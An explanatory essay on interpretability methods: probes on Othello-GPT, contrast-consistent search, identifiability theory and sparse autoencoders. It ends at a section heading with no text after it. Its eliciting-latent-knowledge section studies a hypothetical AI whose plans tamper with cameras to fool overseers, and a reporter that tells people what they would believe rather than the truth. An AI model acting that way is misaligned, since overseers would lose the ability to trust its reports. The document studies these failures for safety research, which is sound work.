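# Finding what a neural network represents about the world when nobody knows which variables to look for

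## What must a probe be told before it can find anything?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network does well at some task. Because nobody writes the intermediate steps by hand, the network may compute facts about the situation behind its input that its makers never specified and its output does not show. Such a fact is a world-state variable. For example, a network given only a list of moves in a board game might compute the colour of the disc on one square. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, has a good tool, the probe, for testing whether a network tracks a given world-state variable. But researchers must have a variable in mind before they can use a probe, so it cannot find an unanticipated variable, one that the network tracks but no researcher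 has thought to name or label.

### Activations and a network that plays Othello

An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer and one position of its input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or moves in a game. The network keeps a running list of numbers (a vector) for each position, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. Researchers call it the residual stream. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write one layer's work as two additions, which together come to

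$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

where $x^l$ is the vector on entering layer $l$, attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) processes each position separately. Anyone with access to the model can copy out the vector after any layer. The numbers come without captions.

The standard example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board, and black moves first. Each move must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network's only training data were lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, with each move written as the name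 of a square. Li and colleagues trained it to predict the next move without giving it the board or the rules. The network has eight layers, and its residual stream holds 512 numbers for each move in the sequence.

After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move in only 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% beforehand. Memorising the training games does not explain this. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened on C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy still predicted an illegal move in only 0.02% of cases. A single move can change the colour of discs far away, so it seemed likely that the network was tracking something like a board.

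### The board probe

A probe is a small classifier that uses a network's activations to predict a variable researchers have chosen. In the usual procedure, which Jin and Rinard (2024) describe in *Latent Causal Probing*, researchers first define a task and label a dataset, then train the probe to predict those labels from the activations. The network itself doesn't change during this training.

For Othello, the variable is the state of the board, where each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. A linear probe for one square multiplies the 512 numbers by a 512 by 3 table of weights to get a score for each state, and predicts the state with the highest score. Probes for all 64 squares have a little over 98,000 weights in total. The labels are easy to produce, because a short program can replay any list of moves by the rules and record the true state of every square.

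The variable comes from that program. Whatever Othello-GPT computes, this probe can return only one of three states for each of 64 squares. If the network also tracked which player was ahead, the probe would give no hint of it. A poor score shows only that a probe of this type cannot read this variable under this labelling. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists the need to define properties in advance as a limitation of the method, and concludes that probes have so far been useful mainly to people who already had expectations about which properties matter.

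Li and colleagues found that linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the error of about 27% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network. A nonlinear probe, which has one extra layer of computation between the activation and the guess, reduced the error to 1.7%, while its error on the untrained network stayed above 25%. They concluded that Othello-GPT represents the board in a nonlinear form.

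The comparison with an untrained network matters because a probe's score means little without a reference point. Some of the score may come from the probe learning the task for itself: Jin and Rinard point to earlier work in which probes trained on randomised labels did about as well, on certain tasks, as probes trained on real ones. Some may come from what the input gives away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to read every score against a floor, which is what a declared set of simple inputs already predicts, and a ceiling, which is the most that the full input could predict:

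$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In one of Garg's tests, on a transformer that pools the results of simulated studies, the probe's score for an internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe therefore recovered about the same share of the available range before the change (78%) as after it (82%), so the lower score alone doesn't show that the representation broke down.

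A high probe score against a fair baseline doesn't show whether the network uses the variable. The usual test is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and checking whether behaviour changes as predicted. Li and colleagues used a related but more laborious method. They adjusted the activations step by step until the nonlinear probe's output matched a board with one square altered, let the network finish its computation, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on altered boards that no legal game could reach, so the network evidently uses its board representation to predict moves.

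### Black and white, or mine and theirs

The labels were still off in one respect. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, was uneasy that such a simple network should need a nonlinear probe, and examined its individual neurons. His *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a neuron in layer 5 that responded on odd moves when one square was white and another black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Colour alone doesn't explain this pattern, but it makes sense if the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. This is arguably the more natural way to represent the board, because Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and swapping the colour of every disc turns black's legal moves into white's.

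A short opening shows the difference. In the notation of Li and colleagues, black's four possible first moves are C5, D6, E3 and F4, so the game must start with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If black plays F4, the white disc on E4 is trapped between F4 and D4 and turns black. If white then plays F3, the same disc is trapped diagonally between F3 and D5 and turns white again. Below, "mine" means the colour of the player about to move.

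| Square | Colour after F4 | Relative label (white to move) | Colour after F3 | Relative label (black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4 | black | theirs | black | mine |
| E4 | black | theirs | white | theirs |
| D5 | white | mine | white | theirs |
| F3 | empty | empty | white | theirs |

The disc on D4 stayed the same colour between the two positions but its relative label changed, while the disc on E4 changed colour and kept its relative label.

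This also explains why the linear probe failed. Let $m$ be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let $t$ be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black exactly when $m \times t = +1$. Suppose the activations hold $m$ and $t$ but not their product, and a linear probe computes $am + bt + c$, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The two cases where the disc is black require $a + b + c > 0$ and $-a - b + c > 0$, and adding these gives $c > 0$. The two cases where it is white require $a - b + c < 0$ and $-a + b + c < 0$, and adding these gives $c < 0$. No choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfies all four inequalities. A nonlinear probe can combine $m$ and $t$, and Nanda guesses that the probe of Li and colleagues did this.

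Linear probes were more accurate when they labelled squares as mine, theirs or empty rather than black, white or empty. In the tests of Nanda and colleagues, always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game was right 61.8% of the time. A linear probe for black, white and empty reached 75.0% at its best layer, and a nonlinear probe reached 98.7%. A linear probe for mine, theirs and empty reached 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracy for these relative labels, rising from 90.8% at the earliest layer to 99.5%. The relative labels also made steering simpler. Nanda and colleagues turned one of "their" discs into "mine" by adding a multiple of a single direction to the residual stream, and errors in the predicted moves fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

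Nanda and colleagues found that the network encodes another variable besides the relative board, which is whether a disc changed colour on the latest move. A linear probe for these discs reached an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 97 out of 100. When they subtracted the corresponding direction for one such disc, the predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal had the disc not changed colour, with 0.49 errors on average against 1.69 without the edit. They call this encoding unexpected, since a transformer does not build each board by updating the last one. They also saw that, from about move 30, the network predicted the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board could be read correctly, so some other variable may be involved. They suggest a few candidates, such as whether a square is surrounded by "my" discs, but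 had not tested them. Even in a simple game, then, researchers first chose an awkward version of the main variable and missed at least one other. A probe could confirm each variable only after somebody had thought of it.

### Consequences that nobody has a label for

Othello is an easy case because a program can label everything on the board. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which people cannot supply the labels that matter. In this imagined case, an AI system runs a vault with a diamond inside. A predictor takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. A search procedure then picks the actions whose predicted footage people like best. Some sequences would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But to predict that footage correctly,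 the predictor must somewhere have computed that the swap or tampering would happen. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it has computed in such cases.

The obvious remedy is to train an extra output, much like a probe, on scenes simple enough for people to label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues call this output a reporter, and the hope is that it will also answer correctly in the hard scenes. But a reporter could fit those labels equally well by translating the predictor's internal variables into human terms or by predicting what a person watching the footage would say. These two kinds of reporter give different answers only where people cannot tell what happened, so there are no labels to choose between them.

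Better-informed labellers help up to a point. Christiano and colleagues consider an attack that corrupts a computer's memory by exploiting some property of transistors, under conditions that look innocuous and through physical principles that no human understands. The predictor could represent this attack, but nobody could write the labelling rule because humans have no concept of the variable involved. Worse, the predictor's variables might not correspond to human concepts at all, a possibility they call ontology mismatch. They were unsure how common this is in practice, but noted that large language models already contained a lot of internal structure that no one could recognise.

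Overseers do not necessarily need a name for every mechanism. Christiano and colleagues argue that if a model honestly answered the question "Is the diamond still in the room?", people could reject a bad plan without knowing how it worked. One broad question can replace many specific labels. This seems right and makes the problem considerably smaller, but it depends on honest answers and on somebody asking a question broad enough to cover the harm.

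*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training strategy that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour can guarantee an honest system, even if the training feedback is free of mistakes. The theorem leaves open how often such training would work, and it does not cover methods that look at the activations. In the paper's formal definition, a question consists of a variable's name, and the answer gives that variable's value. Even an honest system would therefore not reveal a consequence that nobody has named and that no broader question covers. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) still lists the elicitation problem among the key problems in AI safety.

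### Finding, naming and checking

Nanda's work on Othello-GPT involved three tasks that an ordinary probe study combines. He found a variable when he noticed a neuron whose response reversed on alternate moves, named it when he saw that "mine" and "theirs" made sense of the reversal, and then checked it with a new probe and with steering. In an ordinary probe study, the researcher names the variable first and labels the data with its values, so finding it amounts to fitting a classifier's weights. When nobody has anticipated the variable, a method must produce a candidate, meaning a variable not yet tested, before anyone can say what it is.

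*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It classifies probing as a method that starts with a given role and identifies the components that fill it. It contrasts this with reverse engineering that starts from the components, in which researchers decompose the network, describe what the parts do and validate the descriptions. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of directions from activations alone, are used for the decomposition step. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) introduces them alongside probes as tools for studying Othello-GPT.

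Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A method may find a direction that reliably shifts a network's output without revealing what the direction represents. A check can also succeed when researchers describe a variable differently from how the network stores it. Li and colleagues edited the board in terms of black and white and reduced the errors to 0.12, close to the 0.10 that Nanda and colleagues reached with "mine" and "theirs", because anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one labelling into the other. The edit by Li and colleagues showed that the network uses the information, but did not reveal that the network stores it in a different form. Such an edit also wouldn't settle whether a language model that represents a claim believes it, which requires a different kind of test.

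## What can take the place of labels?

A method that works without labels has only the network's activations, which do not determine a single set of variables. Any rule that turns the 512 numbers of an Othello-GPT activation into a single value defines a possible variable. Such rules include "the disc on E4 is black" and "the disc on E4 is mine", but also unwanted ones like "the disc on E4 is black and the fortieth number is above 0.3". In a probe study, researchers choose one of these rules by supplying labels. Without labels, they have to base the choice on an assumption about what the network's real variables are like.

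### Two variables that no amount of data can separate

Statisticians call this problem identifiability. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of data. They give a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and shows heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the mean divided by the standard deviation. It is therefore the same for a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 as for a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, and no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings.

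The same can happen to variables inside a network. Suppose a network tracks two independent quantities, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and stores them as two numbers. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees to get two new quantities:

$$u = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{s_2 - s_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Both $u$ and $v$ have variance 1, and their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $s_2$ and $s_1$, which is zero. The probability density is also the same, because it depends only on the distance from the origin, which the rotation does not change:

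$$p(s_1, s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi} e^{-(u^2 + v^2)/2}$$

The data form a round cloud in either set of axes. Someone who sees only the activations has no reason to prefer $s_1$ and $s_2$ to $u$ and $v$, or to any other rotation, and more data will not help.

Suppose instead that the variables are sparse, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ each zero on 90% of inputs, independently of one another. Both are zero on 81% of inputs, exactly one is active on 18%, and both are active on 1%. Nearly all the points now lie on a cross formed by the original axes, and the rotated axes no longer line up with it. An input with $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$ has $u = 0.71$ and $v = -0.71$, so one active variable becomes two. On average, an input has 0.2 active variables in the original description and 0.38 in the rotated one. A method that favors fewer active variables will therefore select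 the original description.

Independent component analysis (ICA), a standard technique for separating mixed signals, uses a broader version of this idea. A sum of independent variables tends to look more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so ICA searches for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that this recovers the original variables, apart from details such as their scale, if the mixing is linear and the variables are independent and non-Gaussian.

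A network may also track more variables than an activation has numbers, in which case their directions must overlap. Sparsity can still help here. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) shows that data built from a few active entries of a dictionary typically have only one such sparse description, up to reordering and rescaling, if there are enough random samples. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data and gives a sufficient number of samples,

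$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m$$

for a dictionary of $m$ entries with $k$ active at a time. With 10 entries and 2 active, this is 460 samples. With 1,000 entries and 10 active, it is more than $10^{27}$. Fewer samples may well be enough in practice, but at realistic sizes this guarantee is out of reach.

Overlap also makes variables harder to recover when they are not sparse enough. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three variables stored as two numbers. The first number is the first variable, and the second is the second variable minus the third. If the true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the network stores 0.5 and 0.2, and a sparse autoencoder (a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active dictionary entries) recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second variable, which was the strongest, now looks weaker than the first,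 and the third is missing. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery is exact and unique when the true variables are so sparse that more than one is almost never active at a time, but not in general.

Variables that always appear together are a further difficulty. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) requires, among other conditions, that no two dictionary entries always occur together and that entries that sometimes occur together point in sufficiently different directions. The paper defines identifiability for sparse autoencoders as agreement between separate training runs, because researchers can measure this without knowing the true variables. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient for having found the true variables, since two runs could agree on a wrong answer.

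### The impossibility theorem and ways around it

All of this assumes that the variables combine linearly. If they can mix in any way, the fact that they are non-Gaussian no longer helps to identify them. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) describes why. If we stretch each variable until its distribution is Gaussian, rotate, and then undo the stretching, the result has the same distribution as the original, but each new variable is a blend of the old ones.

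Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a general theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent variables that have a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. A method given only the resulting data cannot tell the original variables from the blended ones, so if it recovers one set, it fails to recover the other. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning the separate factors behind data without labels is impossible unless the method is built to favor some solutions over others and the data suit that choice.

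They also tested how much this matters in practice by training more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to separate such factors. The random starting point and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some runs were good, but there seemed to be no way to identify them without labels. This is arguably more discouraging than the theorem, which allows that real data might have a helpful structure.

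Several kinds of extra assumption restore identifiability. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains that observing context, meaning an additional variable such as the time segment or the experimental condition, is enough if the distributions of the hidden variables change sufficiently with it. In the Gaussian example, if the variance of $s_1$ rises to 4 in the second half of the data while that of $s_2$ stays at 1, the covariance of $u$ and $v$ in that half is −1.5, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) instead restricts the mixing, which must behave near each point like a linear map that keeps the variables' directions at right angles. The variables are then recoverable unless more than one of them is Gaussian, in which case the rotation problem returns.

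Interpretability researchers often assume that a network stores its variables along straight directions, which reduces the general problem to the linear one. They can also test a direction by steering, which is an advantage over the methods in the theorem, which only observe data.

### Contrast-consistent search

The first well-known attempt to find a language model's knowledge without labels used logic instead. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction in the activations that obeys the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They reasoned that few other features in a language model would obey this rule, so a direction that does probably represents truth.

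CCS turns each yes-no question into a pair of texts, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the researchers copy out the activations. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", because otherwise the most obvious difference within each pair would be the last word. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for the "Yes" version and $p^-$ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average over all questions of

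$$L = \underbrace{\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min(p^+, p^-)^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe could minimise it by giving 0.5 every time. The confidence term penalises this because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. The loss does not determine which of the two groups of answers is true, so Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the better result.

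CCS was tested on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average, against 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unusual format may have caused the drop, because a footnote reports that the model behaved much the same when the questions at the start had correct answers. This weakens the evidence that the model represented correct answers it didn't give.

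### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that features other than truth can also satisfy the logical rule. Let $h$ be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$ has a consistency loss of $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$. Its confidence loss is also zero, because one of its two probabilities is always zero, so a probe for even numbers of letters would get a perfect score. The paper also proves that, under a slightly corrected version of the loss, for any CCS probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way and has exactly the same loss.

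These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. In the first, they had CCS classify film reviews as positive or negative after adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. With the language model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. Two standard methods that do not use logical consistency, principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the direction of greatest variation) and k-means clustering, also picked up the random word.

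A more realistic version of the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only be detecting whether the last word of the prompt matches the word she used. A probe trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the right answer was still in the activations.

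The failures varied by method and model. In a third experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla then followed her on company texts, but PCA and k-means mostly gave the right topic. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was accurate with or without this explanation. In the film review test, the probes for that model picked up Alice's opinion only after she repeated it several times. There is strong evidence that CCS can find the wrong feature, but weaker evidence about how often it would do so with ordinary prompts.

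Farquhar and colleagues expect better consistency rules to have the same problem. Language models learn from text by groups of people with conflicting beliefs, and representing what each group would say helps the models. The beliefs of a political party or a fictional character are also mostly consistent, so they will pass most tests of consistency. Farquhar and colleagues doubt the response that a model has only a few truth-like features, which people could list and check one by one.

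### What later work made of it

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn. On statements about which country a city is in, full CCS was right 99% of the time, compared with 98% with only the confidence term and 70% with only the consistency term. The confidence term, which Burns and colleagues had added to block a trivial solution, evidently contributed most to the accuracy. Schouten and Bloem found that it pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. This fits the finding of Farquhar and colleagues that CCS and PCA give similar answers.

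They then replaced the training procedure with a direct calculation that returns a ranked list of directions, each with a score for how strongly it separates the two halves of the pairs. One dataset on which CCS had performed little better than chance contains questions about everyday causes and effects. The top direction for this dataset separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. For example, when a man cut in front of the speaker in a queue, it distinguished "I confronted him" from "I smiled at him". The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best CCS probe.

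Researchers still use CCS. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds on it and treats the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. This interpretation is hard to justify without ruling out other features that would produce the same output.

CCS is also limited as a way to find unanticipated variables, because researchers choose the contrast before they begin. To look for truth, they first build pairs of texts that should differ in truth, and only after that do they work without labels. But the failures of CCS are more encouraging for discovery than for lie detection. It returned a direction nobody had asked for, which separates pleasant events from unpleasant ones, and Schouten and Bloem could name it by reading the examples at its two extremes.

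### Four assumptions in place of labels

Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few of the network's variables are active on any one input. This assumption fits a variable like "the text mentions a bridge" better than one like "whose turn it is in Othello", which has a value on every move.

Clustering and geometric analysis assume that a variable leaves a regular pattern, so that inputs with the same value lie close together or a gradual change traces a simple curve. These methods may miss a weak variable when a strong one is also present, as happened with the film reviews containing "Banana" and "Shed".

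In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in text and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. The method assumes that words can express what matters in the activation. The difficult case is the attack on computer memory that Christiano and colleagues imagined, because people have no concept for it and perhaps no words.

Methods that work backward from behaviour assume that a variable worth finding changes what the network does. They can miss a variable that doesn't affect the network's behaviour on the inputs tested. They also may not show how the network stores the variables they find, as with the edits to Othello-GPT's board.

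## How do sparse autoencoders find variables, and how much of a known board do they recover?

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features, each with a direction in activation space, and rebuilds the activations on each input from a few of these features at different strengths. For most networks, nobody can check whether the features match the variables the network tracks, because nobody has a list of those variables. Board games are the main exception. A program can compute the true board, so researchers have used these games to measure how much of it the method recovers.

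### Superposition

The dictionary has more entries than an activation has numbers, because networks seem to store more variables than that. Researchers call this superposition, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives it as the reason for using sparse autoencoders.

A space of 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. *From States to Dynamics* reports that two random directions in the residual stream of Othello-GPT have a cosine similarity of about 0.035 in magnitude, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. If a network stored two variables along such directions, a reading of one would include about 3.5% of the other. Interference from ten other active variables would typically add up to about 14% of one variable's strength, which a network could probably tolerate, but interference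 from 400 would add up to almost 90%. Superposition therefore works well only when few variables are active at once, and sparse autoencoders depend on the same condition.

Superposition also means that each number in an activation responds to many unrelated variables, so researchers cannot interpret the numbers one by one.

### Encoder, decoder and penalty

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f(x)$, and the decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, write the standard version as

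$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

The encoder first subtracts a constant vector, $b_d$, from the activation. For each feature, it then computes a weighted sum of the resulting numbers, using the feature's row of weights in the table $W_e$. It adds an offset from $b_e$, which can act as a threshold, and sets any negative result to zero (ReLU). The result is the feature's strength. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction, a column of $W_d$ with length 1, then sums these products and adds $b_d$ back.

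Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

$$L = \underbrace{\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

Without the penalty, a dictionary of 1,024 entries could consist of the 512 axes and their opposites, which would rebuild every activation perfectly but provide no new information. The penalty increases the training loss when many entries are used at once, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this effect.

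The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If the right strength is 1, training minimises $(1-a)^2 + \lambda a$ over the strength $a$, which gives $a = 1 - \lambda/2$. Karvonen and colleagues reduce this problem by penalising $f_i^p$ instead of $f_i$, and lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. Two features at strength 0.5 incur the same penalty as one feature at strength 1 when $p = 1$, but 1.74 times the penalty when $p = 0.2$, so training favours the single feature without shrinking its strength as much.

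The TopK variant removes the penalty and limits the number of active features directly. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, write its encoder as

$$f(x) = \text{TopK}_K\left(\text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e)\right)$$

where TopK keeps the $K$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Other variants change how the encoder decides that a feature is active. A gated autoencoder makes that decision separately from the estimate of the feature's strength, while a JumpReLU autoencoder sets a strength to zero below a learned threshold and leaves it unchanged above.

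### Three variables in two numbers

Suppose a network tracks three variables and has only two numbers to store them in. It could give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

Suppose also that the autoencoder has learned these three directions, its encoder and decoder use the same weights, and all its constants are zero. The table shows what happens when one, two or three variables have strength 1.

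| True strengths | Activation | Encoder's sums | Strengths after ReLU | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (0.25, 0.43) |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | (0, 0) |

When only one variable is active, the leaks into the other two are negative, so the ReLU removes them and the recovery is perfect. When two are active, the autoencoder identifies the right two but halves their strengths. When all three are active, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were active. These errors are rare if each variable is active on 10% of inputs, independently of the others, because at most one is then active on 97.2% of inputs. Principal component analysis would not help, because the data varies equally in every direction.

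Training often finds these directions only in part. Xiao and Wilson built samples from 16 random directions in eight dimensions, using two at a time, and trained TopK autoencoders on them. They then matched each learned direction to a true one and averaged the cosine similarities, which gave 0.84 at best. When they stretched some axes of the data up to 100 times more than others, which loses no information, the average fell to about 0.5. If an axis is stretched 100 times, the same error relative to the original data adds 10,000 times as much to the squared reconstruction error, so training mainly reduces errors along the most stretched axes. A real network might likewise represent an important variable with small activations, and a sparse autoencoder could then easily fail to learn it.

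### From a direction to a name

Training produces directions and strengths but no names. To name a feature, researchers run the network on many inputs, sort the inputs by the feature's strength, and look for what the top ones have in common. (For dictionaries with very many features, they usually leave this reading to a language model.)

Karvonen and colleagues did this for a transformer trained on the written moves of 16 million human chess games. One feature was active when the player to move could capture *en passant*, a pawn capture that is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn advances two squares. Another seemed to detect a knight on e2 when black was to move and on e7 when white was. It may therefore mean that the opponent has a knight on the e-file, one square in front of their back rank. Karvonen and colleagues call these matches subjective.

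They also found that features they could interpret typically described the board relative to the player about to move, as in "my king is pinned". Li and colleagues missed this labelling when they chose black and white for their Othello probes. By 2024 researchers knew to expect it, so the autoencoder did not discover it, but the result suggests that the method can correct a poor choice of labels.

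A name based on a feature's strongest examples may not fit the rest. In one chess dictionary, 98% of the positions that activated feature 172 had a white knight on f3, and 79% had a black bishop on g4. Among positions that activated it above half its maximum strength, 98% had the bishop. Someone who read only the strongest examples would name the feature after both pieces, although at lower strengths the knight is present much more reliably than the bishop.

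### Recognised names and open passages

In language models, one of the more striking finds is a pair of features that show whether a model recognises a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, using published sparse autoencoders. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then computed, for each feature $j$ and each type of name $t$, how much more often the feature was active on unknown names than on known ones, and chose the feature whose worst result across the four types was best:

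$$\max_j \min_t \left( f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t} \right)$$

Reversing the signs in the same calculation gave a feature for known names, which was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men". The unknown-name feature was active on the invented names "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

Ferrando and colleagues tested the features by steering the chat version of the model. When they added the unknown-name direction, the smaller Gemma model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write to this direction, refusals fell sharply. In one case, the model declined to say when Wilson Brown was born, but with the known-name direction added, it called him a baseball player and invented a birthday. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1. The added vectors were large,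 about twice the length of the normal residual stream vector, but the change to the weights supports the same conclusion without adding a vector.

Mazes give a cleaner example. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find the path through small mazes. The input lists the maze's connections, which are pairs of neighbouring cells with an open passage between them, in random order with a semicolon after each. The start, the target and the path follow. Spies and colleagues examined two models, Stan and Terry, which differ mainly in how they encode token positions. Stan solved 96.6% of mazes and Terry solved 94.3%.

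In Terry, each connection corresponded to a single feature at the semicolon, whereas in Stan each involved two features, one specific to the connection and one active at semicolons in general. Nobody had predicted this arrangement, but a second autoencoder trained on Stan also found it. Spies and colleagues suggest that it explains why earlier attempts to edit such models through probes had failed, since a direction fitted to labels would mix the two features.

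Spies and colleagues also switched features on and off to see whether the models' paths changed to suit the altered maze. Adding a connection generally worked better than removing one. In Stan, adding one succeeded in 35% of cases, even though the model failed when given the same enlarged maze as text. Further support comes from the models' first layer, where some attention heads copy the cells of each connection to the semicolon. In Stan, the directions these heads write closely matched the autoencoder's features once the researchers accounted for the general semicolon feature.

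In both studies, however, researchers used labels to pick out the features. Ferrando and colleagues sorted names into known and unknown before looking at any features. Spies and colleagues first compared mazes with and without a given connection, which worked only some of the time, and then trained decision trees on labelled examples to locate the right features. These results show that an autoencoder trained without labels can contain a variable that matters, but they are weaker evidence that someone who didn't know what to look for would have found it. The semicolon feature is the best counterexample, because it turned up even though the labels were for connections.

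### Nine squares, then 33

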